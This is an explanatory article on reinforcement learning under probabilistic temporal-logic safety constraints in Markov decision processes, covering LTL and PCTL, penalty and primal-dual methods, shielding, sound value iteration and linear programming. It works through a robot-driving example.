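# Reinforcement learning under probabilistic temporal-logic constraints in Markov decision processes

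## Earning reward while keeping the probability of failure under a bound

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step. At each step the agent is in some state and chooses an action, chance determines the next state, and the agent may collect a reward. The model came out of operations research in the 1950s and is now the standard setting for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves its behaviour by trial and error. The agent's only goal is usually to earn as much reward as possible. Many applications add a second demand. For example, a delivery drone should be quick, but it should also hit a building on at most one flight in ten thousand. Temporal logic, a family of formal languages for describing how a system behaves over time, can express such demands exactly. The constrained problem is then to earn as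 much reward as possible while keeping the probability of violating a temporal-logic formula under a fixed bound.

### Markov decision processes, policies and a robot on two stretches of road

A finite MDP has a finite set of states, including an initial state, and a finite set of actions in each state. Its transition model gives the probability P(s, a, s′) that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. This probability depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent reached that state. A reward function assigns a number to each step.

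A robot has to drive two stretches of road, s0 and then s1. On each stretch it can go fast, which earns 1 point but causes a crash with probability 0.1, or slow, which earns nothing and never causes a crash. The robot earns the point for going fast even if it crashes, and a crash ends the run. This MDP has four states: s0, s1, arrived and crashed. The crashed state is the only bad state, meaning one that the robot should avoid under the safety requirement.

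A policy is a rule for choosing actions (the verification literature often says "scheduler" or "strategy"). A deterministic policy always chooses a single action, while a randomised policy may choose at random among several. A memoryless policy depends only on the current state, while a history-dependent policy may use everything that has happened so far. Fixing a policy turns the decision process into a Markov chain. If the policy π is memoryless, the agent moves from s to s′ with probability Σₐ π(a | s) P(s, a, s′). Every event that concerns a run then has a definite probability, and the probability of ever reaching a bad state is the policy's risk.

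The robot has four deterministic policies.

| On s0 | On s1 | Risk | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| slow | slow | 0 | 0 |
| fast | slow | 0.1 | 1 |
| slow | fast | 0.1 | 1 |
| fast | fast | 0.19 | 1.9 |

The last row describes a robot that always drives fast. It crashes on the first stretch with probability 0.1. With probability 0.9 it survives and drives fast again, which adds 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 to the risk and 0.9 to the expected reward.

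Suppose the robot's owner accepts a crash probability of at most 0.15. Driving fast twice would exceed this bound. The best deterministic choice is to drive fast on exactly one stretch, which leaves 0.05 of the permitted risk unused. A randomised policy can use that remaining risk to earn more reward.

The table assumes that the number 0.1 is known. A reinforcement learning agent usually starts without knowing the transition model or the reward function, and learns by acting and observing the next state and the reward. Q-learning, a classic algorithm, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward that follows action a in state s. After each step it moves that estimate a little towards r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), where r is the reward just received, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the next state s′, and the discount factor γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count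 for less. The estimates become accurate given enough experience of every action in every state, including the dangerous ones. Without safeguards, the robot would learn from its own crashes that driving fast causes them.

### Writing requirements in temporal logic

Amir Pnueli proposed linear temporal logic (LTL) in 1977 as a language for verifying computer programs. An LTL formula describes a whole run from start to infinity; a run that stops counts as staying in its last state forever. Its building blocks are simple statements such as "crash" or "depot", each true or false in any given state. The usual "not" (¬), "and" and "or" combine them, along with four temporal operators. X φ ("next") means that φ holds at the next step. φ U ψ ("until") means that ψ holds at some point and φ holds at every step before it. F φ ("eventually") means that φ holds now or later, and G φ ("always") that it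 holds now and at every later step. Three common requirements look like this:

| Requirement | LTL formula |
|---|---|
| Never crash | G ¬crash |
| Reach the depot, and do not crash on the way | ¬crash U depot |
| Return to the charger again and again | G F charger |

The third formula requires that at every step a visit to the charger still lies ahead, which is possible only if the visits never stop.

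LTL formulas contain no probabilities; a run either satisfies a formula or does not. Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), which Hansson and Jonsson published in 1994, adds probabilities to the formulas. Its main operator, as presented in Katoen's *Modeling and Verification of Probabilistic Systems*, puts a threshold on the probability of a property of paths. For example, in PRISM, a probabilistic model checker (a program that computes whether a formula holds in a model), P<0.1 [ F fail ] means that the probability of eventually failing is below 0.1. Such a formula is true or false in a state, so it can be nested inside another formula. P≥0.9 [ F P≤0.01 [ F crash ] ] requires that, with probability at least 0.9, the robot reaches a state from which its risk of ever crashing is at most 0.01. However, PCTL allows only a single temporal operator in each pair of brackets, so G F charger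 does not fit inside one pair.

In an MDP, the probability of a crash depends on the policy, so a bound on it must specify whether it holds for every policy or for some policy. A verifier who distrusts the controller wants the bound to hold for every policy, while someone designing an agent wants to find one policy that satisfies it.

### Safety and liveness

*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) formalizes the distinction between requirements that fail at a definite moment and those that do not. A property is a safety property if every run that violates it has a finite beginning after which no continuation can satisfy the property. "Never crash" is a safety property because nothing that happens after a crash can undo the violation. A property is a liveness property if every finite beginning has some continuation that satisfies it. "Return to the charger again and again" is a liveness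 property because a robot that has not visited the charger for a million steps can still visit it infinitely often afterward.

Reaching the depot without a crash is neither a safety property nor a liveness property. It is an "until" property, and Alpern and Schneider use the general form of "until" as their example of a mixture: one part forbids something from happening too early (safety), and the other requires something to happen eventually (liveness). They also prove that every property of runs is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. With a deadline, as in "reach the depot within 20 steps", the requirement to reach the depot becomes a pure safety property, because any failure is known by step 20.

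A violation of a safety formula occurs at a specific time, so a monitor can detect it and a learning algorithm can count it. But no monitor can establish from a finite log that a robot has violated G F charger.

### The formal problem

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, state the constrained problem for the simplest safety property, the avoidance of bad states. Given a finite MDP, a bound p and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, find a policy π that maximises

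J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ) ]  subject to  Pr(π ever reaches a bad state) ≤ p.

Here R(sₜ) is the reward in the state at time t. The problem has a solution only if the minimal risk from the initial state, the lowest any policy can achieve, is at most p. Some requirements on sequences of states and actions can also be expressed as avoiding bad states. For "never drive fast twice in a row", one records the last action in each state and adds a bad state that is reached by driving fast a second time in a row. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues point out that the same construction works for every safety formula of LTL if an automaton (a small machine that tracks progress on the formula) replaces the record of the last action.

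The constraint has no discount factor or time limit, so small risks accumulate over the whole run. An agent with a 0.001 risk of failure at every step fails within a thousand steps with probability 0.63, and eventually with probability 1. A bound below 1 on an endless run is therefore attainable only if the agent can eventually stay in states where it need take no further risk. *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Subramanian and Paternain, 2023) avoids this condition by fixing a horizon T. It requires the agent to stay in the safe set from time 0 to time T with probability at least 1 − δ, which is the same kind of bound with δ in the role of p.

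The missing discount also explains why the search has to include history-dependent policies. In an ordinary discounted MDP, some memoryless policy is always optimal. Here, going fast at time t earns γᵗ points, which shrinks over time, while a crash uses up as much of the permitted risk at step 500 as at step 1. An agent that returns to the same state later may therefore do better to drive more slowly. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues note that an optimal memoryless policy may not exist when the reward and the constraint have different discount factors. This problem does not arise for the two-stretch robot, because it visits each stretch at most once.

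### A budget for expected cost

Most work on safe reinforcement learning bounds an expected cost rather than the probability of failure. In a constrained MDP, each step has a cost as well as a reward, and the expected total cost must stay below a budget. Ayton and Williams (2018) observe in *Vulcan* that a bound on the probability of failure can be written this way if failure ends the run. Entering a failure state has a cost of 1 and every other step has a cost of 0, so the total cost of a run is 0 or 1, and its expectation is the probability of failure. The robot's bound of 0.15 is such a budget, and standard tools for constrained MDPs, such as linear programming, apply to it.

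The equivalence fails when a run can continue after a violation. A limit of one unsafe step per run allows a policy that enters an unsafe state for one step in every run, so its risk is 1. Chen and colleagues criticize the cost formulation in general for accepting violations in all runs as long as their amount stays under the threshold. Discounting the costs also breaks the equivalence. With γ = 0.99, a crash at step 500 adds less than 0.007 to the discounted cost.

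A sufficiently strict budget implies the probability bound. The probability of at least one unsafe step never exceeds the expected number of unsafe steps, so keeping that number at or below δ is enough, though often stricter than necessary. For example, a policy that enters the bad states on 5% of runs and stays there for five steps each time has a risk of 0.05, which satisfies a bound of 0.1. Its expected number of unsafe steps is 0.25, which exceeds the corresponding budget. Chen and colleagues show that this strictness reduces reward by at most λδT/(T + 1), where λ, the Lagrange multiplier of the budget constraint, measures how much reward a slight loosening of the budget would add. When safety requires giving up a lot of reward, λ is large and the bound on the loss is weak. At δ = 0 the two formulations coincide. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita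 and colleagues (2026) likewise distinguish the two for robotics, noting that a suitable cost function can imply the probability constraint but is not equivalent to it.

### A penalty fixes a price

The most familiar approach is to subtract a fixed penalty M from the reward whenever the agent fails, then run any ordinary learning algorithm. This does not bound the probability of failure.

The robot example shows how badly a penalty can work. Each of the robot's policies earns exactly 10 points per unit of risk, as the table shows, so with a penalty of M per crash, a policy with risk r scores (10 − M) · r. If M is below 10, the best policy is to drive fast twice, with a risk of 0.19. If M is above 10, the best policy is to drive slowly twice and earn nothing. At M = 10 all policies tie, so no penalty singles out the policy the owner wants. Ayton and Williams construct a similar case with three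 actions, under a risk bound that grows with the expected reward. The riskiest action is best for every penalty below 125 and the safest for every penalty above it, while the best permitted action is never the sole best choice. They credit Undurti and How (2010) with showing that such problems exist.

This problem is probably not limited to small examples. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) reports an experiment on Ant-Circle, a simulated locomotion task, in which a penalty coefficient of 1 produced policies with very large constraint costs and a coefficient of 5 produced policies that never learned to earn any reward. This is only one task, but the jump from one extreme to the other is what we would expect from the arithmetic in the robot example.

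Penalising only the excess over the bound works better, but a smooth penalty can still leave a small violation. Suppose the robot may randomise, and its score is 10r minus ρ times the square of the excess of its risk r over 0.15. Once ρ is at least 125, the risk that maximises the score is 0.15 + 5/ρ, which is 0.155 for ρ = 1000. The violation shrinks as ρ grows but never disappears. *CSPO* (2026) notes that smooth penalties of this type typically match the constrained problem only as ρ tends to infinity, and that large coefficients can make learning noisy and overly conservative. Certain penalties with a kink at the bound do work with a finite coefficient, under extra conditions. For the robot, a penalty of ρ times the excess is enough for any ρ above 10, but the designer has to know that threshold.

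Primal-dual algorithms adjust the penalty for failure automatically, raising it when the policy's risk is above the bound and lowering it when the risk is below. If the robot finds the best policy for each penalty exactly, the penalty hovers around 10 and the policy alternates between driving slowly twice and driving fast twice. The average risk over the whole search can then satisfy the bound even when the current policy does not. Chen and colleagues accordingly claim feasibility "on average" for their primal-dual method.

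### What the agent knows, and when it has to be safe

Everything in the robot's table depends on the transition model. If the true probability of a crash on a fast stretch is 0.16, the supposedly acceptable policy of going fast once has a risk of 0.16 and violates the bound. More careful optimisation would not have revealed this, because a guarantee computed from a model applies only to that model. Methods therefore differ first in whether they take the transition probabilities as given, estimate them from data or do without them.

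An engineer may have a good model of when a robot crashes without knowing how much energy it will use on each road surface. For such settings, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues assume that the safety-relevant part of the model is known and use it to build a shield, a component that restricts the agent's actions. The agent then learns about reward within those restrictions, using any standard algorithm.

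Finally, the bound may have to hold while the agent is still learning, or only for the policy it ends up with. Bounding only the final policy is enough in a simulator, where crashes do no harm, but not on a real road. Even a bound that holds during learning limits the risk of each run, not of the training as a whole, so a thousand training runs at a risk of 0.15 each still produce 150 crashes on average. Shielding keeps the bound during learning if the safety model is correct. This is much harder without a model, and Mestres and colleagues note that the common constrained-optimisation methods generally give no guarantee during learning. If their own method starts from a policy that meets the bound, it keeps each later policy within a margin of the bound, with high probability over a fixed number of updates. The margin depends on the bias of the estimates and on sampling error. If the first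 policy is unsafe, the violation decays towards that margin as the updates go on. For the robot, with a sampling error of 0.01 and a failure probability of 0.001 per update, their sufficient condition calls for about 120,000 runs before every update. They also acknowledge that their experiments on a humanoid robot and a drone do not meet all the assumptions of the theory.

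## Computing the probability that a formula holds, from 1985 to sound value iteration

When the transition model is fully known, a policy's risk and the lowest risk any policy can achieve can be calculated from the model instead of learned from crashes. Probabilistic model checking studies how to do this. In 1985, Moshe Vardi showed how to decide whether an LTL formula holds with probability 1 in a finite program that mixes random moves with free choices, whatever those choices are. Such a program is an MDP. Vardi's method only answers yes or no, but its technique of translating the formula into an automaton and running it alongside the program is still standard. Hansson and Jonsson's 1994 paper on PCTL gave an algorithm for checking numerical bounds such as "at least 98%". It works on Markov chains, which have no choices, and the number of arithmetic operations is polynomial in the size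 of both the formula and the chain. In 1995, Bianco and de Alfaro extended such checks to systems with choices, with a running time still polynomial in the size of the system. The same year, Courcoubetis and Yannakakis showed that Vardi's problem can be solved for an MDP in time polynomial in the size of the model but doubly exponential in the length of the formula, and that no algorithm can avoid this doubly exponential growth in the worst case.

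### The lowest and highest risk from each state

In the earlier example, the robot never crashed when it drove slowly, so its minimal risk was 0. Now suppose the road is icy, so that driving slowly causes a crash with probability 0.01 on each stretch, and driving fast still causes one with probability 0.1.

The calculation starts by finding the states whose minimal risk is exactly 0 or 1, which requires only the graph of possible transitions and no arithmetic on probabilities. To find the zero-risk states, a program takes all states that are not bad and repeatedly removes every state in which each action might lead outside the set, until there are none left to remove. From each remaining state, the agent has an action that certainly keeps it inside the set, so the minimal risk there is 0. The program then finds the states from which no path reaches the zero-risk set without passing through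 a bad state. Their minimal risk is 1, because the agent has nowhere to stay safely and will eventually reach a bad state. On the icy road, the program removes both stretches in the first pass because every action there can end in a crash, so only "arrived" remains in the zero-risk set. Both stretches can still lead to "arrived", so their minimal risk lies strictly between 0 and 1.

These results depend only on which transitions are possible. If the true crash probability of slow driving were 0.03 instead of 0.01, the same states would have minimal risk 0. Values strictly between 0 and 1 can change when the transition probabilities change.

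To find them, let β(s) be the minimal risk from state s. Then β(s) = 1 if s is bad, and otherwise

β(s) = minₐ Σ P(s, a, s′) β(s′),

where the sum runs over the next states s′. The agent takes the action after which the average remaining risk is lowest. For the robot, with slow driving listed first in each pair, this gives

β(s1) = min(0.01, 0.1) = 0.01

β(s0) = min(0.01 + 0.99 × 0.01, 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01) = min(0.0199, 0.109) = 0.0199.

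Replacing the minimum with a maximum gives the highest risk of any policy, which is 0.1 from s1 and 0.19 from s0. Starting from s0, the robot has to weigh reward against risk only if the bound is between 0.0199 and 0.19, because no policy can meet a lower bound and every policy meets a higher one. If slow driving actually causes a crash with probability 0.02, the minimal risk rises to 0.0396, so no policy can meet a bound of 0.03, even though it is above the minimum computed earlier.

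Quatmann and Katoen (2018) note in *Sound Value Iteration* that some deterministic memoryless policy achieves the maximum, and the same is true of the minimum. The agent needs randomisation and memory only when it must also earn reward under the bound.

The equation for β can have several solutions, so Hamel-De le Court and colleagues define the minimal risk as the smallest one. Suppose the robot can also park at s0 indefinitely. The equation there becomes β(s0) = min(β(s0), 0.0199), which every number from 0 to 0.0199 satisfies. The minimal risk is 0, because the robot can stay parked and never crash. The graph analysis removes this ambiguity for minimal risk by setting β to 0 in advance at every zero-risk state, including s0, which leaves the equation with only one solution.

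Linear programming solves the equation directly. It treats each β(s) as an unknown, replaces the minimum with one inequality per action, β(s) ≤ Σ P(s, a, s′) β(s′), and maximizes the sum of the unknowns subject to these inequalities. On the icy road without parking, the inequalities for slow driving hold with equality, and the solution is again 0.01 and 0.0199.

Value iteration starts from a guess of 0 for every state that is not bad and repeatedly applies the right-hand side of the equation. After k passes, the value of a state is the lowest achievable probability of a crash within k steps. For the robot, the first pass gives 0.01 in both states, the second raises s0 to 0.0199, and the third changes nothing because the road has no loops. In a model with loops, the values usually keep rising towards the true risk without reaching it.

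### From a safety formula to a set of bad states

The equation only deals with reaching bad states, but a safety formula can concern the order or number of events. An automaton run alongside the MDP can keep track of these. It reads the run state by state and enters a rejecting state as soon as it has read a bad prefix, which is a finite start of a run after which the formula can no longer hold. The product of the MDP and the automaton pairs each state of one with a state of the other. When an action a leads from s to s′ with probability P(s, a, s′), the product moves from (s, q) to (s′, q′) with the same probability, where q′ is the automaton's next state after reading s′. The bad states of the product are the pairs (s, q) in which q is rejecting.

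For example, suppose a robot has to drive three stretches of road. It now never skids when it drives slowly. When it drives fast, it skids with probability 0.1, then recovers and continues to the next stretch. Its owner tolerates at most one skid. In LTL, this requirement is G (skid → X G ¬skid), where the arrow means "implies". Whenever the robot skids, it must never skid again from the next step on. The automaton needs three states, for no skids, one skid and two skids, and the last is rejecting.

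The product contains one copy of each stretch for every number of skids that could have happened before it. Working backwards from the third stretch gives the highest risk.

| Stretch ahead | Skids so far | Highest risk of a second skid |
|---|---|---|
| third | 0 | 0 |
| third | 1 | 0.1 |
| second | 0 | 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.01 |
| second | 1 | 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19 |
| first | 0 | 0.1 × 0.19 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.028 |

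A robot that always drives fast therefore violates the formula with probability 0.028, the highest probability under any policy. The robot can reduce this risk to 0 by driving fast until the first skid and slowly afterwards. On the original road this policy needs memory, because the robot's speed on the third stretch depends on whether it has already skidded. The policy needs no memory in the product, where the automaton's state already records earlier skids.

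The automaton has to be deterministic, meaning that its current state and the MDP state it reads determine exactly one next automaton state. In a nondeterministic automaton, the right choice of next state may depend on how the run continues, and a policy in the product would have to make that choice before the later random transitions have occurred.

### End components and formulas about infinite runs

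A liveness formula such as G F charger has no bad prefixes. The product can still be built, but with an automaton that accepts or rejects infinite runs. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (2021), a survey of these methods, uses a deterministic Rabin automaton. This automaton has a list of pairs of state sets, and it accepts a run if, for at least one pair, the run visits the first set only finitely often and the second infinitely often.

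Whether a run satisfies such a condition depends only on which states it visits infinitely often. An end component is a set of states, with some permitted actions in each, such that no permitted action can lead out of the set and the agent can use these actions to get from any state in the set to any other. In a finite MDP, under any policy, the states that a run visits infinitely often form an end component with probability 1. An end component is accepting if, for some Rabin pair, it contains no state from the pair's first set and at least one from its second. Once inside an accepting end component, an agent that chooses among the permitted actions at random visits every state there infinitely often with probability 1, which satisfies the formula. The highest probability of satisfying an LTL formula is therefore the highest probability of reaching an accepting end component of the product.

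Suppose a robot at a junction can wait or set off for a depot with a charger. If it sets off, it reaches the depot with probability 0.9 and otherwise gets stuck in a ditch permanently. Once at the depot, it can shuttle between the yard and the charger forever. This MDP has three separate places where the robot can stay forever: the junction, if it keeps choosing "wait", the depot and the ditch. Only the depot contains the charger, so the highest probability of satisfying G F charger is 0.9. The lowest is 1 minus the highest probability of satisfying the negated formula. The robot can satisfy the negation with probability 1 by waiting at the junction forever, so the lowest probability of satisfying G F charger is 0.

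The program again finds the end components by graph analysis. For each Rabin pair, it deletes the states that the run may visit only finitely often. It then computes the maximal end components of the remaining states and keeps those that contain a state from the pair's second set. The only equations it has to solve are those for reachability. *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2024) justifies studying reachability so closely on the grounds that LTL and long-run average reward both reduce to variants of it.

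### The cost of PCTL and LTL

A model checker needs no automaton for a PCTL formula. It works from the innermost brackets outwards and marks the states in which each part is true. The requirement from the previous section, P≥0.9 [ F P≤0.01 [ F crash ] ], can be checked this way for the robot on the icy road, with each probability bound required to hold under every policy. The highest probability of a crash is 0 in "arrived", 0.1 in s1 and 0.19 in s0, so among these three states the inner part holds only in "arrived". The outer part then depends on the lowest probability of reaching "arrived". This is 0.9 from s1, where the formula holds, and 0.81 from s0, where it fails.

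Each probability operator requires one reachability computation, so the work grows linearly with the number of operators and polynomially with the size of the MDP. A step limit inside an operator, such as "within 20 steps", multiplies the number of passes. For LTL, the worst-case bound is doubly exponential in the length of the formula, because translating the formula into a nondeterministic automaton can increase its size exponentially, and making the automaton deterministic can do so again. In practice, formulas tend to be short, while a model with a few dozen variables can have billions of states, so the size of the MDP is often the harder limit.

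### PRISM and Storm

PRISM, under development since about 2002, and Storm, about ten years old, are open-source programs that implement these algorithms. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck et al., 2026) demonstrates the workflow on a children's board game in which the players try to collect all the fruit from four trees before a raven arrives. The user describes the rules in PRISM's modelling language or in Python, and Storm generates the 22,469 reachable states and their transitions. For the query Pmax=? [ F "PlayersWon" ], Storm returns the highest probability of winning, 0.6314, and, on request, a policy that achieves it. For a robot, Pmin=? [ F "crash" ] would give the lowest achievable probability of a crash.

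The result for the game also depends on Storm's precision setting, which is 10⁻⁶ by default. When Volk and colleagues relax it to 0.1, Storm returns 0.5815 for the same query, which is 0.05 too low but still within the precision they requested.

### Value iteration can stop too early

The error was not guaranteed to stay within the requested precision. Ordinary value iteration stops when one pass changes the values by less than a tolerance ε. In a discounted problem this test is sound, because each pass shrinks the remaining error by at least the factor γ, so a small change implies a small error. Risk has no discount factor, so the values may change slowly while they are still far from correct.

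Suppose a robot has broken down at the roadside. In each step a truck hits it with probability 0.0001, a recovery vehicle collects it with probability 0.0001, and otherwise it keeps waiting. The two outcomes are equally likely, so the risk of an eventual collision is 0.5. After k passes, value iteration has computed 0.5 × (1 − 0.9998ᵏ), the probability of a collision within k steps. The first pass changes the value by 0.0001, so with a tolerance of 0.001 the algorithm stops there and returns a risk of 0.0001. An owner who allows a risk of at most 0.15 would accept that result. With a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ the algorithm runs for about 23,000 passes and returns 0.495. The error is 0.005, or 5,000 times the tolerance.

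Quatmann and Katoen tested this with PRISM and Storm. For a small MDP in which the highest probability of reaching the target is 0.75, both tools returned 0.7248 at a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ and 0.7497 at 10⁻⁸. A user can't tell from the output which tolerance is small enough. In a safety analysis, the direction of the error matters as much as its size. Value iteration starts from 0 and approaches the risk from below, so stopping early always makes the system look safer than it is. If the target had been a crash, either tool at a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ would have reported that the system satisfied a bound of 0.73, even though the worst policy exceeds it.

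According to *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes*, popular model checkers gave only such lower bounds, without a sound stopping rule, until about a decade before that paper appeared. The problem attracted little attention partly because it seldom caused noticeable errors. In *Optimistic Value Iteration*, Hartmanns and Kaminski (2019) observe that the reported value was within the tolerance on most published case studies. The first known failures were constructed examples, but by 2019 researchers had also found the problem in benchmarks and real case studies.

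### Three ways to obtain an upper bound

The standard fix is to also compute an upper bound on the risk. Haddad and Monmege proposed interval iteration in *Reachability in MDPs* (2014). It runs value iteration twice in parallel, once from 0 and once from 1. The true risk always lies between the two values, so when they are less than 2ε apart, their midpoint is within ε of the true risk. A second group found the same stopping rule independently. For the robot at the roadside, the upper value after k passes is 0.5 × (1 + 0.9998ᵏ), and the gap falls below 2 × 10⁻⁶ after about 65,600 passes. On Quatmann and Katoen's example, interval iteration gave the right answer but needed roughly 300,000 passes.

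The upper values reach the true risk only if the equation has a single solution. The graph analysis ensures this for the minimal risk, but the maximal risk needs an extra step. If the robot on the icy road can park at s0, its maximal risk satisfies x(s0) = max(x(s0), 0.19). An upper value that starts at 1 then stays at 1, because the parking action keeps reproducing it. Interval iteration therefore first merges each end component in which the outcome is still undecided into a single state and keeps only the actions that lead out of it. This removes the parking action, so the upper value falls to 0.19.

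Sound value iteration, the method of Quatmann and Katoen, calculates its bounds from two probabilities. For every state whose outcome is still open, it tracks the probability x of reaching the target within k steps and the probability y that the outcome is still open after k steps. In a Markov chain, let r be the highest risk from any open state. A run that is still open after k steps has a risk of at most r from there, so the x and y of the highest-risk state satisfy r ≤ x + y · r, and therefore r ≤ x / (1 − y). The largest such ratio over all the open states is an upper bound on the risk, and the smallest is a lower bound by the same argument. For the robot at the roadside, the first pass gives x = 0.0001 and y = 0.9998, so the ratio is exactly 0.5. Sound value iteration therefore needs only one pass for this example, while interval iteration took tens of thousands.

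In an MDP, the ratio alone can give a wrong bound, because the actions that look best over the next k steps may not be best in the long run. Quatmann and Katoen give an example with a true value of 0.5 in which, after two passes, the ratios for the actions chosen so far would give an incorrect upper bound of 0.29. Their algorithm therefore also records how low the upper bound may go before a different action would look better, and does not lower the bound past that point. In the example, the bound stays at 0.75 at this stage. Across 130 combinations of model and property, their method was on average about 20% faster than interval iteration.

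Hartmanns and Kaminski's optimistic value iteration relies on ordinary value iteration usually being right. It runs ordinary value iteration until the usual stopping test succeeds, then adds a small margin to every value to get a candidate upper bound u. It then applies the equation to u. If no value increases, u is an upper bound, because further passes can only lower the values, and never below the smallest solution. In the roadside example, ordinary value iteration stops at 0.495, and the first candidate is 0.495001. Applying the equation gives 0.0001 + 0.9998 × 0.495001 = 0.495002, which is higher, so the algorithm rejects the candidate, tightens its tolerance and continues. A candidate of 0.51 would have passed, since it drops to 0.509998, but it would be too loose for the requested precision.

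The method does not need to merge end components when it computes probabilities, but it is not guaranteed to terminate, because it may never find a candidate that passes the test. It did terminate on all 94 benchmark cases that Hartmanns and Kaminski tried, and in most of them it took less than 50% longer than ordinary value iteration. All three sound methods agreed with the reference result wherever one existed, but ordinary value iteration sometimes did not.

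Linear programming takes polynomial time, while value iteration can take exponentially many passes. In *The Revised Practitioner's Guide to MDP Model Checking Algorithms* (2026), Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues compared the approaches in the model checkers Storm and mcsta, using ten linear-programming solvers. They constructed a simple family of MDPs on which every solver that used floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers, gave wrong results. Exact fractions avoid the rounding but take much longer. They still recommend value iteration or its optimistic variant by default, and other algorithms in particular settings.

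### Checking the result instead of trusting the program

A sound algorithm can still produce a wrong number if its description or implementation contains a mistake. Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues (2025), in *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs*, report that the published pseudocode of sound value iteration has a small omission, which affects only one of the 78 models in a standard benchmark collection. They also found that mcsta's interval iteration for expected rewards fails to converge on some inputs. In response, they proved interval iteration correct in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, from the mathematics of MDPs down to low-level code. The code rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up, so rounding errors can widen the interval but never exclude the true value. In their experiments, the code was competitive with existing tools.

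In *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*, Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025) leave the model checker unverified and have it produce evidence that a much simpler program can check. To certify an upper bound on the minimal risk, the model checker lists one number per state, and the simpler program confirms that applying the equation once increases none of them. Optimistic value iteration uses the same test. For the icy road, the numbers 0.02 for s0 and 0.01 for s1 pass, because the equation turns them into 0.0199 and 0.01. This proves that some policy has a risk of at most 0.02, if the crash probabilities in the model are right.

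The reverse test alone does not prove a lower bound. With parking allowed at s0, the value 0.0199 would pass that test although the true minimal risk is 0. The certificate therefore also assigns a whole number to every state with a positive lower bound, and bad states get 0. The checker confirms that every action available in a numbered state that is not bad has some chance of leading to a state with a smaller number. Parking leads only back to s0, so no number works for s0 and the checker rejects the false bound. Chatterjee and colleagues added these certificates to Storm, proved the checker correct in Isabelle/HOL and used it to certify reference results for the benchmark collection.

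Shielding also requires upper bounds of this kind. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues require an upper bound on the minimal risk for every state, and applying the equation must not increase that bound. A lower bound could underestimate the risk, so the shield could let the agent enter a state from which no sufficiently safe policy exists.

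## Combining a temporal constraint with a reward, 1999 to 2014

The robot's owner wants the policy that earns the most reward while keeping risk within a bound. On the original road without ice, the best deterministic policy under a bound of 0.15 earns 1 point. If the transition model and the reward are known, linear programming can find a better policy without trial and error. The standard reference for this approach is Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. Verification researchers extended the approach to temporal-logic formulas in the following decade.

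### A linear program over visit counts

The unknowns in the program are expected visit counts. Let x(s, a) be the expected number of times during a run that the robot is in state s and takes action a. These counts must balance, because the robot leaves each stretch of road exactly as often as it arrives there. It starts at s0 once. It reaches s1 with probability 0.9 after driving fast and with probability 1 after driving slowly. This gives two equations:

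x(s0, fast) + x(s0, slow) = 1

x(s1, fast) + x(s1, slow) = 0.9 · x(s0, fast) + x(s0, slow)

No count may be negative. The reward is the expected number of fast stretches, and the risk is a tenth of that, because a run contains at most one crash. The program is therefore to maximise

x(s0, fast) + x(s1, fast)  subject to  0.1 · (x(s0, fast) + x(s1, fast)) ≤ 0.15.

The optimum is 1.5 points. One solution has x(s0, fast) = 1, x(s0, slow) = 0, x(s1, fast) = 0.5 and x(s1, slow) = 0.4. Dividing each count by the total for its state gives a policy. The robot always drives fast on the first stretch and drives fast on the second with probability 0.5/0.9 = 5/9. Its risk is 0.1 + 0.9 × 5/9 × 0.1 = 0.15.

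Randomisation is necessary here because no deterministic policy has a risk of exactly 0.15, but the robot has to randomise on at most one stretch. This is because a linear program like this one has an optimal solution with at most as many positive unknowns as constraints, which is three for the robot, and each stretch that the robot visits needs at least one positive count.

Memory would not help the robot. The reward and the risk depend only on the counts, and the counts of any history-dependent policy satisfy the same two equations, so some memoryless policy has the same counts and does just as well. In an MDP with loops this argument needs more care, because a robot that parks forever has an infinite visit count. Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2008) deal with this in *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* for problems that set a minimum probability of reaching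 each of several target sets, where a run ends as soon as it reaches a target. They first remove every state from which no target is reachable. They then prove that if any policy meets all the minimum probabilities, a memoryless randomised policy does too, and that the linear program finds one in polynomial time.

The optimal policy leaves no margin for error in the model. If the true probability of a crash from fast driving is 0.12 instead of 0.1, the robot's risk rises from 0.15 to about 0.179, which violates the bound. The deterministic policy of driving fast once would still satisfy the bound, with a risk of 0.12. Whenever the risk bound limits the reward, the optimal policy's risk equals the bound, so even a slight underestimate of the risk can lead to a violation.

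### Pareto curves

An owner who has not yet settled on a bound may want to know how much reward each possible bound allows. The Pareto curve shows this. It consists of the pairs of risk and reward that no policy can improve in one respect without making the other worse. On the original road the curve is a straight line from no risk and no reward to a risk of 0.19 and 1.9 points. On the icy road, where slow driving causes a crash with probability 0.01, the deterministic policies give these values:

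| On s0 | On s1 | Risk | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| slow | slow | 0.0199 | 0 |
| slow | fast | 0.109 | 0.99 |
| fast | slow | 0.109 | 1 |
| fast | fast | 0.19 | 1.9 |

Driving fast on the first stretch is slightly better than driving fast on the second, because the robot may crash before it gets to the second. The other three policies are the corners of the Pareto curve. The robot can achieve any point on the line between two policies by choosing at random between them at the start, so the curve consists of straight segments that join the corners.

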